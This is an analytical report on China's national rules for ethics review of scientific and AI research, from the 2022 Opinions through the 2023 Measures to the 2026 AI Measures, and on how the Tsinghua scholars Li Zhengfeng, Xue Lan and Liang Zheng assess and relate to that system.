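# Tsinghua Scholars on China's Science and Technology Ethics Rules for AI Research

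## The 2022 Opinions and the Tsinghua scholars around them

China's national system of ethics review for scientific research requires universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to submit work in sensitive areas to an ethics committee. For the riskiest projects, a government department also arranges a second review by outside experts. Most of the system is based on three documents. The Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions) set out its aims and division of work in March 2022. The trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures) added the procedure. In spring 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued separate trial Measures for AI (the 2026 AI Measures).

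Three scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing have commented on this system or on the wider governance of AI. Xue Lan and Liang Zheng are from the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM), and Li Zhengfeng is from the School of Social Sciences. All three have advised government, so how readers should interpret their judgements depends partly on how close each was to the rule-making.

### What the term means

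"Science and technology ethics" translates *keji lunli* (科技伦理). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the 2022 text into English as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), which defines the term as the "value concepts and behavioral norms" that people must follow in scientific research, technology development and similar work. This is much broader than the research ethics of a university review board, which mostly covers human subjects and laboratory animals. The definition applies to a company developing a model as much as to a biologist. The range of harms is also broader and includes threats to public security and the security of society, which other countries would usually treat as matters of safety or national security.

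Wang Shuo, of Tsinghua's School of Social Sciences, argues in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that the term "S&T ethics" has become broader than both research ethics and the ethics of technology. In Wang's view, it is moving towards a social ethics for a technological age, and its core concepts have become vaguer as their use has spread.

### Why the Opinions came out, and what changed from the draft

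On 24 July 2019, the Party's central reform commission called science and technology ethics a set of value standards that research must observe, according to Pan and Yang's *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理* (2023), an article on the role of the scientific community. China announced a plan for a national ethics committee the same day. Zhai Xiaomei, deputy director of the health commission's expert committee on medical ethics, said in China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) that people had long called for a top-level body to unify the supervision of research.

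When the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions in March 2022, they wrote that existing governance had weak institutional mechanisms, incomplete rules, and uneven development across fields, and could no longer keep up with the needs of innovation. Biology and AI show the unevenness. Wang Xiaoli of the Chinese Academy of Sciences points out in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, a paper on the ethics of biotechnology, that the Civil Code has had a clause on medical and research work with human genes and embryos since January 2021. The nearest counterpart for AI was a set of ethical norms from September 2021, which its issuers offered as guidance.

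In the China News Service interview *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?*, Li Zhengfeng gave a historical explanation for why China began with a comprehensive national document. He said that ethics committees appeared in Europe and America in the 1960s and governance there grew from the bottom up, while China started late and has to build a whole system in a short time.

The science ministry had circulated a draft for comment on 28 July 2021, available in English as CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The final text is stricter than the draft in some places and looser in others. It adds a requirement to comply with the law and a second expert check on high-risk research. The draft called only for studying a list of high-risk activities, while the final text requires the national commission to draw one up and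 anyone carrying out such activities to register them.

Other changes weakened the rules. The final text dropped lifetime bans on offenders and kept only fixed-term ones. Ethics teaching went from a compulsory part of relevant degrees to an "important" one. The ministry had also proposed a public register of ethics committees and of projects with major ethical risks, with supervision by society at large. The final text keeps registration but drops the word "public" and the social supervision, a loss for anyone outside the system who wants to know what the committees are doing.

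The title also changed, from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which CSET's translator reads as a downgrade in authority. The change seems to have come late, since Wang Xiaoli reports that the central reform commission approved the text under the longer title. It is hard to conclude much from the change, because neither version explains the new name, some of the duties became stricter under it, and the two offices that issued the final text are at the top of the Party and the government.

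### Five requirements and five principles

The Opinions contain two easily confused lists: five governance requirements for how officials and institutions should run the system, and five ethical principles that researchers' work must respect.

The first requirement is "ethics first," or prevention at the source. Teams are to consider ethical questions from project planning through development, rather than waiting for a scandal. The second requirement, which was added late, is compliance with laws and regulations. The third is agile governance, which means that authorities watch for emerging risks and quickly adjust their methods and the ethical norms as the technology changes. The last two are fit with China's national conditions, meaning its stage of development and its culture, and open cooperation with other countries.

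Ethics first and agile governance conflict slightly, because prevention at the source favours settled requirements that researchers can know before starting work, while agility favours requirements that can change the following year. The Opinions contain no rule for choosing between the two principles, but they set a general aim of promoting innovation and preventing risk together. They also list "self-reliance" in science and technology among the goals of ethics governance.

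The five principles are these:

- Advance human wellbeing. Research should serve economic development, social progress, people's livelihoods and the environment.
- Respect the right to life. Researchers should avoid physical and psychological harm as far as possible, respect dignity and privacy, and let participants know what they are joining and choose whether to join. The rules for laboratory animals also sit here.
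- Persist in fairness and justice, which includes preventing discrimination and prejudice.
- Control risks rationally. Researchers should assess uncertainty objectively and guard against misuse of their results.
- Maintain openness and transparency, with disclosure mechanisms for work that raises major or sensitive ethical issues.

None of these was written for AI, though several apply to it easily. Privacy is relevant to training data, discrimination to automated decisions, and misuse to powerful general models. The list doesn't specify how much risk is too much, or how a committee should weigh a gain in wellbeing against a loss of privacy.

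### Who does what

The Opinions spread the work over several levels.

| Body | Its work under the 2022 Opinions |
|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Ethics Commission | Guides and coordinates the national system, draws up the list of high-risk activities, receives regular reports from regulators and localities |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Runs the Commission's secretariat from day to day |
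| Member institutions of the Commission | Write norms, handle review and oversight, and run education, each within its own remit |
| Sector regulators and local authorities | Supervise ethics committees and high-risk research in their own field or area, organise expert checks, investigate major cases |
| Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies | Carry the main responsibility: set up committees, manage risks, investigate their own violations first |
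| Project leaders | Keep research within the scope that the committee approved |

The 2021 draft made the Commission the "highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination in the field. The final text omits that phrase and leaves the Commission to guide and coordinate. Sector regulators are responsible for direct supervision, which helps explain why the industry ministry, not the Commission, later led the work on the AI rules.

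The Opinions give research institutions the heaviest responsibilities, and the wording of one determines which AI groups must set up an ethics committee. In CSET's English version, the requirement covers organisations working in life sciences, medicine or AI, "or" whose research involves sensitive areas, so every AI laboratory in China would need a committee. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), has no "or" and combines the two conditions. An organisation in one of these fields must have a committee if its research touches an ethically sensitive area, though the Opinions do not define "sensitive". AI groups whose work is not sensitive are therefore exempt from the firm requirement, but are still covered by a general instruction to set up committees "based on their actual situations".

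The two general offices also wanted scientific societies to take part, and called for a new China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. More than three years later, in November 2025, the society was still labelled "in preparation" when it organised a national ethics forum in Shanghai, according to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025).

### Why the Opinions needed further rules

An "opinions" document is a policy instruction to officials and institutions, not a statute. It can assign a task without specifying how to do it, as the 2022 Opinions repeatedly do. They require high-risk research to be registered "in accordance with regulations", but there was not yet a list of what counted as high-risk. They require committees to be independent, but leave their membership, voting and deadlines to later standards. A laboratory head who read the text in March 2022 would have learned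 that ethics review was now a national priority, but not how to get a project through it.

Under the 2022 Opinions, an offender may have to stop the research, return the funding, give up honours or stay out of government-funded projects for a time. Party members also face Party discipline. Employers, funders or the Party can already impose most of these penalties, and several have little effect on a private company that pays for its own AI research. The general offices seem to have recognised this weakness, since they called for ethics provisions in the basic legislation on innovation and for more legislative research on life sciences, medicine and AI.

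More detailed rules followed in stages. In October 2022 the Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, issued trial rules for its institutes, *中共中国科学院党组关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）* (2022), which put the Academy's ethics committee in charge of coordination. Around the same time Ge and An (2022), in *Review and prospect of the construction of governance system*, identified implementation, institutional responsibility and researchers' ethical literacy as the prominent issues. They were not writing as hostile critics, since both work at the strategy institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for scientific societies.

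The national review procedure did not arrive until September 2023, when ten bodies, including the science ministry and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, signed the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the official text of the 2023 Measures. Article 1 bases the Measures on the Science and Technology Progress Law and the 2022 Opinions, and Article 3 repeats the five ethical principles, which a committee now has to apply to researchers' work. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft AI version, dates the final text to April 2026, four years after the Opinions.

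### The three scholars and their documented part

Xue Lan holds the most senior posts of the three. Between 2000 and 2018 he was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of SPPM. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, which is part of Tsinghua, according to *Lan Xue*, the college's official biography of him. He also heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance and is a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post. His most relevant post here is chair of the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI, which he still held in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026).

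That committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes a process of research on special topics, drafting and consultation. The Norms contain six basic requirements: human wellbeing, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Another 18 more specific requirements cover the management, development, supply and use of AI. The Norms apply to individuals as well as organisations and count scientific research as part of development.

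Xue explained the release in a short interview that Schwarzman College published. He said that if people ignore a new technology's small problems, they can pile up until society as a whole turns against the technology. He wanted the Norms to set a standard that was clear to companies and usable by government. The committee chose to announce them at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large innovation conference in Beijing, because the announcement would reach the widest audience there.

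Xue chaired the body that issued the 2021 Norms and advocated for them publicly, but there is no record of which sentences he wrote, if any. His role in the Norms also doesn't make him an author of the 2022 Opinions. The two texts share some language about wellbeing and fairness, but the science ministry had published its draft Opinions, with all five principles in place, two months before the Norms appeared.

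Liang Zheng, an economist by training, is a professor at SPPM and vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng* lists his past work on strategic research for the national science and technology programme and his seats on expert groups for the national innovation survey and the innovation dialogue with the United States, but no seat on an ethics body. He often speaks about regulation in general. In an interview with China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2024), for example, he said that rules help the AI industry to develop. Such remarks are about AI governance broadly and are not judgments on ethics review.

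Li Zhengfeng is a professor of sociology. Tsinghua University's *Li Zhengfeng* lists him as a former member of the expert group on revising the Science and Technology Progress Law, which the 2023 Measures cite as a foundation. The listing does not specify which revision, so the link to the ethics rules may be slight. He commented directly on the 2022 Opinions in an interview with a state news agency, but he spoke as a scholar, not as an official interpreter.

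Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has belonged to the national Ethics Commission's AI committee since 2020, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists this membership. Zeng also sits on the expert committee that Xue chairs. The two bodies share at least one member, but they are separate, and the chair of one does not automatically hold a seat on the other.

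No known public record shows that Xue, Liang or Li sat on the Ethics Commission or its AI committee, that any of them drafted the 2022 Opinions or the 2023 Measures, or that the ministry consulted them on either text. Any of them could have submitted comments when the ministry opened its draft in July 2021, since such comments seldom appear in public records. Their assessments are best read as those of well-placed observers, because holding a senior post close to the subject is not evidence of authorship.

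## What the review rules require of AI research

The 2023 Measures turned the aims of the 2022 Opinions into a procedure with votes and deadlines. They are dated 7 September 2023, but the science ministry published them on 8 October and they took effect on 1 December. They still matter for AI because, under Article 35 of the 2026 AI Measures, they apply to anything the newer rules don't cover.

### Which work needs a review

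Article 2, in the English of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), names four kinds of work that need an ethics review:

- research with human participants, including work that uses people's biological samples or personal data
- research with laboratory animals
- work that involves neither directly but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
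- any other work that needs an ethics review under a law or national rule.

An AI team that trains a model on personal data therefore needs a review even if its research involves no volunteers. For a team that uses no personal data, the need for a review depends almost entirely on the clause about risks to health, public order and so on. That clause is very broad because it covers research that "may" pose such risks.

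The clause on other laws also affects some AI companies. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide to the Measures by the law firm Zhong Lun, connects this clause to the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media. Both sets of rules require service providers to have arrangements for ethics review. They don't seem to apply to a university group that builds a recommendation model and only publishes a paper about it.

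### Who needs an ethics committee

Article 4 of the Chinese text repeats the rule in the 2022 Opinions that an AI organisation must have an ethics committee only if its research is ethically sensitive. CSET's translation keeps this condition, as does the China Daily report *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023). Zhong Lun's guide omits it and describes a committee as a legal obligation for AI companies in general.

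Like the Opinions, the Measures don't define "sensitive". Gu, You and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, regretted this in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* because the word determines which companies must set up an ethics committee. They gave developers of new drugs and medical devices as examples of companies that need one, but gave no AI example.

Article 13 requires an organisation without an ethics committee to commission another organisation's committee, in writing, to review its research. The same applies to an organisation whose own committee isn't competent to review the project, and to researchers who have no employer. CSET's English translation merges these researchers with organisations that lack a committee, and so omits a group that the Chinese clause covers.

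A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include scientists from the relevant field, experts in areas such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee could have only one or two, with the organisation's own staff in the majority. The organisation has to pay for the committee and protect its independence, which could be awkward when the committee reviews a project the organisation badly wants.

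### From risk assessment to decision

The process starts with a risk assessment inside the organisation, using a method that the committee writes. If the assessment puts the project within Article 2, the project leader applies for a review. The application includes the research plan, the likely ethical risks and how the team will control them, an emergency plan, the sources of data and funding, and any conflicts of interest. Work with foreign partners must pass the review that each partner's country requires.

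At least five committee members must attend the meeting, including members from the different categories. They can invite outside advisers, who don't vote. For every project, the committee considers whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits. Article 15(5) adds these tests for data and algorithms:

- The team's handling of data, and any new data technology it develops, must follow national rules on data security and personal information.
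- The team must have suitable plans for monitoring data risks and responding to emergencies.
- The design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems must be fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable, and must meet national requirements.
- The ethical risk assessment and emergency plan must be reasonable, and the protection of users' rights must be comprehensive and appropriate.

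A committee can use existing law to apply the data tests. The tests for algorithms are much harder to apply because the Measures set no error rate, fairness metric or testing method, so two competent committees could easily disagree about the same model.

The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and a new review, or refuse. Each decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present. An evenly split committee therefore can't approve or refuse, and the Measures have no tie-break. The committee normally has 30 calendar days from accepting the application, but can extend this in special circumstances. Applicants who object must appeal to the same committee.

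After approval, the committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. The project leader must report changes that could alter the risks.

The rules allow two faster routes, simplified review and emergency review. At least two committee members can conduct a simplified review of a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. They can also use it for small changes to an approved plan and for follow-up reviews of projects that haven't changed much. The case goes to a full meeting if they reach a negative opinion, have doubts, disagree or ask for one. An emergency review generally takes no more than 72 hours, including any expert reconsideration. The committee must include or invite someone from the relevant field and may not lower its standards because of the urgency.

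### Expert reconsideration

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The reconsideration list has seven entries, of which four concern biology and brain implants. The other three cover much of what people worry about in AI:

- human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, psychological or emotional state, or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness
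- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The organisation's own committee judges whether a project is on the list. If a listed project passes the committee's preliminary review, the organisation asks the provincial authority or the relevant national ministry to arrange a panel. Members of the committee can't sit on the panel.

| | Ethics committee | Expert panel |
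|---|---|---|
| Size | At least seven members, with at least five present | At least five experts |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the members present | Two-thirds of all the experts |
| Usual deadline | 30 days from accepting the application | 30 days from receiving the application |
| Follow-up | Within 12 months | Within six months, by the ethics committee |

The panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and whether its assessment of the risks is reasonable. The panel must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. This gives it some room to favour a strategically useful project. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

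Under Article 34, a project on the list can skip the panel if it already needs government approval or similar regulation, and if ethical compliance is part of that process. This exemption avoids duplicate work, but it makes the quality of the second check depend on the regulator that replaces the panel.

### Registration and penalties

An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up. If a project is on the reconsideration list, the organisation must register it within 30 days of approval and include the research plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it must submit reports on the committee's work and on its listed projects. As under the 2022 Opinions, the register doesn't have to be public.

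Violations include starting work without approval, going beyond the approved scope and forging approval documents. Committee members can also be liable for favouritism or neglect of duty. The organisation investigates first. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the body above it takes over. If a private company has no such body, the provincial science department takes over.

The Measures set no fines of their own, but Gu and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law. It lets authorities confiscate illegal gains, as well as impose the funding penalties already in the 2022 Opinions. In serious cases, authorities can also publicise the violation and temporarily bar the offender from applying for research licences. Confiscation and licence bans could hurt a private AI company. However, Article 112 concerns research that violates ethics, so it is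 less clear what would happen to a company that skipped the review of a harmless project.

### An invented example: emergency triage

Suppose a university builds a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency and assigns them to treatment without a nurse's approval. The project needs a review under Article 2 because the team trains the system on patient records and plans to test it in a hospital. The research would probably also count as sensitive, so the university should have its own ethics committee.

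Six of the committee's seven members attend the meeting. Two-thirds of six is four, and meeting the threshold exactly is enough under Article 52, so the project needs four votes. If only five had attended, it would still need four, because two-thirds of five is more than three.

The system makes health decisions with a high degree of autonomy, so it also needs expert reconsideration. On a five-expert panel, four must approve, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against because the panel counts all its experts. If both bodies take their full 30 days, the university waits about two months, plus the time the committee takes to make its final decision, for which the Measures set no separate deadline. The university then registers the project, and the committee reviews it at least every six months.

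If the design changed so that a nurse had to confirm every ranking, the committee might conclude that the system was no longer highly autonomous and didn't need to go to the panel. The Measures don't specify how much human control takes a system off the list. The nurse also might not be a real safeguard, since someone working in a crowded emergency department may simply accept the system's recommendations.

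The hospital trial might also qualify for the Article 34 exemption. Gu and colleagues think the exemption may cover clinical trials that need government approval, provided the approval covers ethics. They add that separate 2023 rules on medical research with people would apply alongside the Measures and might take priority.

In another hypothetical project, a laboratory trains a model to write software using computer-generated programming exercises, with no human participants or personal data. The laboratory needs a review only if the work may pose one of the wider risks in Article 2, such as a risk to public order. A model that writes good software might also write malware, and a possible risk is enough to require a review. The laboratory could still argue that the model is an ordinary research tool.

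The 2023 Measures set no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users to determine whether a model needs review. The laboratory makes the initial judgement itself. If it has no committee, the Measures don't make clear who should write its risk assessment method. The case for reviewing a model trained on general text would be stronger if it could produce persuasive political messages, and the model might even belong on the reconsideration list. But the Measures don't define the ability to mobilise public opinion either.

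### What the 2026 AI Measures changed

The ten issuing bodies adopted the 2026 AI Measures on 20 March 2026 and released them on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, which reproduces the notice. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement a day later. Article 37 of the final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), makes the rules effective from the date of issue, so they were in force for almost two weeks before the public could read them.

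The new rules apply to AI research and development in mainland China if the work may create ethical risks for people's lives, health or dignity, for the environment and sustainable development, or for public order. Human dignity was not in the 2023 wording. Article 2 no longer names personal data or human participants, but the 2023 Measures still require a review for work that uses either. It remains uncertain whether the new rules cover the software-writing project, because they also apply to work that "may" pose a risk.

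Article 9 requires organisations to set up AI ethics committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, so that article's condition about sensitive research appears to carry over. However, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an unofficial translation with commentary, describes a committee as compulsory for every organisation developing AI. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, had required one only from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", which might have exempted a company that hadn't hired enough staff.

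The ethics review committee must still have at least seven members, and five is the quorum. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European standards office in China, incorrectly gives the usual committee size as at least five. The two-thirds voting rule also still applies through the fallback clause. The new rules require the committee to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

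The criteria are more concrete than those of 2023. Article 15 groups them under six headings:

- **Human wellbeing:** the project's scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how the team selects training data, and what it does to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- **Control and trustworthiness:** whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can intervene, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
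- **Transparency:** whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and makes it easier to explain.
- **Traceability:** whether logs record enough about the data and models to trace what happened, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects private data well enough throughout its work.

For the triage system, this lets the committee ask better questions, such as whether hospital staff can override a ranking and whether investigators could later find out why the system sent a patient to the back of the queue. The committee still has no numerical standard for deciding whether the answers are good enough.

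The final text added a separate heading for privacy. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the intended use, misuse and abuse of their technology, but the final text mentions only risks from its expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse under the general principle of controlling risk, but applicants no longer have an explicit duty to address it. This omission matters because the most serious harms from a general-purpose model may come from uses its developers never intended.

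Some deadlines are new as well. Applicants have three working days to appeal, and the reviewers have seven working days to make a new decision if the appeal is well founded. In an emergency, the review before expert reconsideration should take no more than 36 hours.

### Service centres and algorithm filing

The biggest institutional change is the creation of AI ethics review and service centres. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set them up within existing organisations to review projects for anyone without a suitable committee. The centres can also provide training and advice, which should help small companies that can't easily find seven qualified people. A pilot programme began in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

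The authorities can also ask a centre to conduct expert reconsideration. The draft would therefore have allowed a centre to check its own review. Article 11 of the final text bars a centre from both reviewing and reconsidering the same project. The bar doesn't cover advice, so a centre could apparently help a company prepare its application and then review it, unless another rule on conflicts of interest prevented this.

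The industry ministry's science and technology department confirmed in its explanation of the rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that the reconsideration list for AI keeps the three entries from 2023. How the exemption applies to AI has changed. Under Article 26, a project can skip the panel if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval in areas such as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethical compliance. The department presents this as reducing the burden on companies.

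The exemption could remove many of the projects that the list was meant to cover. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that recommendation and deep-synthesis services must file their algorithms if they can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The list covers models with much the same abilities, so how much outside ethical scrutiny they receive may depend on how seriously the officials who handle filings take ethics. Timing is also a problem, because filing concerns a service for users, while ethics review is supposed to begin during research. Article 26 doesn't make clear whether a company can skip the panel because it plans to file later.

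Geopolitechs tells companies that they must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement. Any duty to provide proof would have to come from the filing rules. Officials may well ask about an ethics committee, since Zhong Lun had already reported that a working one was an important criterion in algorithm registration.

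## How the Tsinghua scholars assess the system

Li, Xue and Liang have said far more about governing new technologies in general than about China's ethics review rules. Li discussed the 2022 Opinions in an interview and in a paper he co-wrote in 2024. Liang commented briefly on the 2026 AI Measures a week after their release. None of the three, nor anyone else at SPPM, is known to have commented on the 2023 Measures, although those Measures contain most of the procedure. Xue's known remarks don't address any of the three documents directly, so applying his views to them requires inference.

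### Li Zhengfeng on catching up

Li supports the 2022 Opinions partly because of China's late start and partly because he thinks science has changed. In the China News Service interview, he compared China with Britain in the 16th and 17th centuries and Germany in the 19th, when each was becoming a scientific power. He said scientists then were more likely to study mechanical motion or the inorganic world, while today's life sciences and information technology involve more research on people. A country that wants to become a scientific power today therefore faces ethical problems at almost every step, especially in frontier research.

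The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since 19th-century German doctors also experimented on patients. Still, Li's argument is stronger than just saying that China started late, because a latecomer can copy other countries' rules for established research but has much less to copy for frontier research.

Li says that ethics governance should steer science in a legitimate direction and broaden its path, and he denies that it is meant to hinder science. This is plausible for a whole field, since a scandal could set it back by years, but it is less reassuring for a team whose project a committee has just refused.

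He also said that ethical norms now work alongside administrative controls and law, so they are "no longer entirely soft constraints". This description only partly fits the 2022 Opinions, which added few new penalties. It fits the 2023 Measures better because they require a committee's approval before work begins.

Li doesn't present the Chinese system as a model for every country. He said the best mechanism in one country may not be the best in another, because cultures, institutions and stages of development differ. That is reasonable, but it makes his assessment hard to test, because he didn't say what evidence would show that the system was working badly.

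### Ethics dumping

Li's most practical argument for strong rules is that they guard against "ethics dumping". When one country bars a type of research, researchers may move it to a country that reviews it poorly, whose people then bear the risks. Strong ethics review would therefore protect a country's own people as well as restrict its scientists.

In *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识*, a paper on ethics governance and Chinese modernisation, Wang, Wen and Li (2024) define ethics dumping as research done abroad that the researchers' home country forbids, or might allow but would find controversial. Their examples are He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, genomic research on the San people of southern Africa, cervical cancer screening research in India, and research on blood samples from villagers in Anhui. He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in Shenzhen, so his case fits the definition less well than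 the others.

The paper's evidence that ethics dumping is widespread is thin. The authors write that large clinical trials are moving from high-income to poorer countries, and cite 65,991 studies listed on an American trial registry in March 2024, 64% of them located only outside the United States. But figures from a single date can't show movement, and "outside the United States" includes many rich countries. Trials can also move because costs are lower or patients are easier to recruit. The authors also cite a Mexican survey in which about 43% of respondents thought ethics dumping was common, but the survey measures opinion, not how often dumping happens.

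None of the four examples involves AI. A comparable case might be a foreign company that tests a manipulative chatbot on Chinese users because its own country wouldn't allow the experiment. The 2023 Measures address part of the problem by requiring joint projects to pass the reviews required in each partner's country. Dumping can also go from China to other countries. The 2026 AI Measures cover work in mainland China, so on their own they don't seem to stop a Chinese company from running an experiment abroad that a committee at home would reject.

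Li's proposed remedies vary in tone. In the interview, he called on countries to build trust and give up narrow protectionism and nationalism. The 2024 paper links dumping to China's scientific self-reliance and calls for strict precautions against foreign forces that exploit gaps in Chinese regulation. A country can pursue both aims, but a committee that mainly worries about foreign forces may focus more on who the partner is than on what the project would do to people.

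### What Li thinks is new about current technologies

Li and Liu (2024), in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, discuss science and technology ethics in general and don't mention the 2023 Measures. They think that digital technology, AI and the life sciences have changed ethical problems in six ways:

- The problems appear earlier, during basic research and the first stages of development.
- They spread across industries and affect everyone from individuals to humanity as a whole.
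- They unsettle basic moral ideas, including ideas about what it is to be human.
- They are more uncertain, because technologies develop quickly and accelerate one another.
- They require more specialist knowledge.
- They depend more on where and how people use the technology.

Reviewing research before it starts makes sense because problems appear earlier, but uncertainty is also greater, so that review should not be the only check. Li and Liu give the example of neural networks, which are so opaque and unpredictable that traditional tests for systems with fixed behaviour may no longer work. A committee could approve a model because it tested well and still have little idea how it will behave later.

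Li and Liu propose combining preventive governance with agile governance. They want continual risk assessment and "value-sensitive design", in which developers consider people's values while designing the technology. This partly resolves the conflict between "ethics first" and agility in the 2022 Opinions, because the duty to look for risks early can stay fixed while the norms change. They don't explain what should happen to a project that met the norms when it started but no longer does.

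The scholars also want interdisciplinary review committees that balance the sciences and humanities, and think these committees can help form universal principles for China and the world. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the differences between technologies make accurate, uniform principles very difficult to write.

Wang, Wen and Li call the 2022 Opinions' definition of science and technology ethics narrow because it concerns the professional conduct of people doing research and development. They prefer a broad definition that includes how society spreads and uses technology. Their examples include algorithms that control delivery riders' time so tightly that the riders feel trapped. A committee reviewing the original routing algorithm might never see that problem because it depends on how a company sets its deadlines and pay.

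The paper also contains evidence that the Chinese public has no single view for a committee to apply. In a 2021 survey the authors cite, about 82% of Chinese respondents accepted the "Skynet" facial-recognition surveillance network, but facial recognition was also one of the two technologies respondents viewed most negatively. The authors' research centre ran its own online survey in December 2023, with 3,000 valid responses. About 40% of respondents worried that technology would cause unemployment, and 56% thought it had changed people's judgements of good and bad. The sample matched the population by region and age but was not random, so these percentages are rough.

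The Tsinghua scholars want governance to balance these public demands. The review rules require committees to have outside members, but an outside member could easily be another professor.

Some of Li's institutional questions also remain open. The 2024 paper reports that the Party and state reform plan of March 2023 made the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission an academic and professional expert committee under the Central Science and Technology Commission. That sounds more advisory than the guiding and coordinating role in the 2022 Opinions. The authors still ask how ethics committees should divide their work, and where the responsibilities of government, scientists, companies and the public begin and end. They updated the paper with events as late as March 2024 but didn't discuss the answers already in the 2023 Measures.

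### Xue Lan on the failure of declarations

Before the 2022 Opinions, Xue gave a reason for moving beyond voluntary ethics. In a panel discussion published as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021), he said the traditional way of governing research ethics had stopped working. Under that model, eminent Western scientists met and wrote a declaration, and everyone else followed it.

His evidence came from gene editing. The number of papers on it rose from 7 in 2012 to 2,750 in 2018, with more than 36,000 authors in 92 countries. Xue's team surveyed these authors about the field's more than 60 ethical declarations. About 40% of those who replied had never heard of them, and only 20% had really studied them. Few authors replied, so these figures may not represent the whole field. If researchers interested in ethics were more likely to reply, awareness across the field was even lower.

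The survey also asked whether scientists should pause gene editing. About 30% said yes, more than half said no and 14% were neutral. Xue took this division as a sign that many researchers hadn't thought deeply about the issue. That doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because people who have thought hard about a pause also disagree.

Xue said that AI had similar problems. He recommended more dialogue, a greater role for scientific societies, and international governance that included companies and developing countries. He didn't call for compulsory ethics committees, but his findings support them, because even researchers who have never read a declaration will notice a rule that stops their project from starting.

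In his 2021 interview with Schwarzman College about the Ethical Norms for AI, Xue described innovation and governance as two wheels that drive AI forward together. Like Li, he thinks governance helps technology develop.

### Xue's framework for the life of a technology

Xue and his co-author developed a more detailed account in September 2022, six months after the Opinions. Xue and Pang (2022), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, look for ethical problems in four systems, which they call technology, value, innovation and order. The problems can take the form of uncontrolled risks, disordered behaviour or ethical disorder. The framework then matches a governance strategy to each stage of a technology's life:

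| Stage | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Ethical embedding |
| Design and manufacturing | Ethical assessment |
| Experimental promotion | Ethical adaptation |
| Deployment and application | Ethical construction |

*Ethical governance of artificial intelligence* uses self-driving cars as its case. Embedding might mean programming a car to slow down when it can't identify an object, and assessment might mean checking whether it detects some pedestrians less reliably than others. Adaptation could involve changing both the car and the local traffic rules after a road trial. Construction might mean setting new norms for who is responsible once the cars are in general use.

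At these stages, some actors supply facts about ethical problems, others supply expertise and analysis, and others express ethical emotions or provide tools for regulation. Including emotions is unusual but sensible. People who live near a test route may fear the cars without being able to give a technical reason, and regulators should know about that fear before the trial expands.

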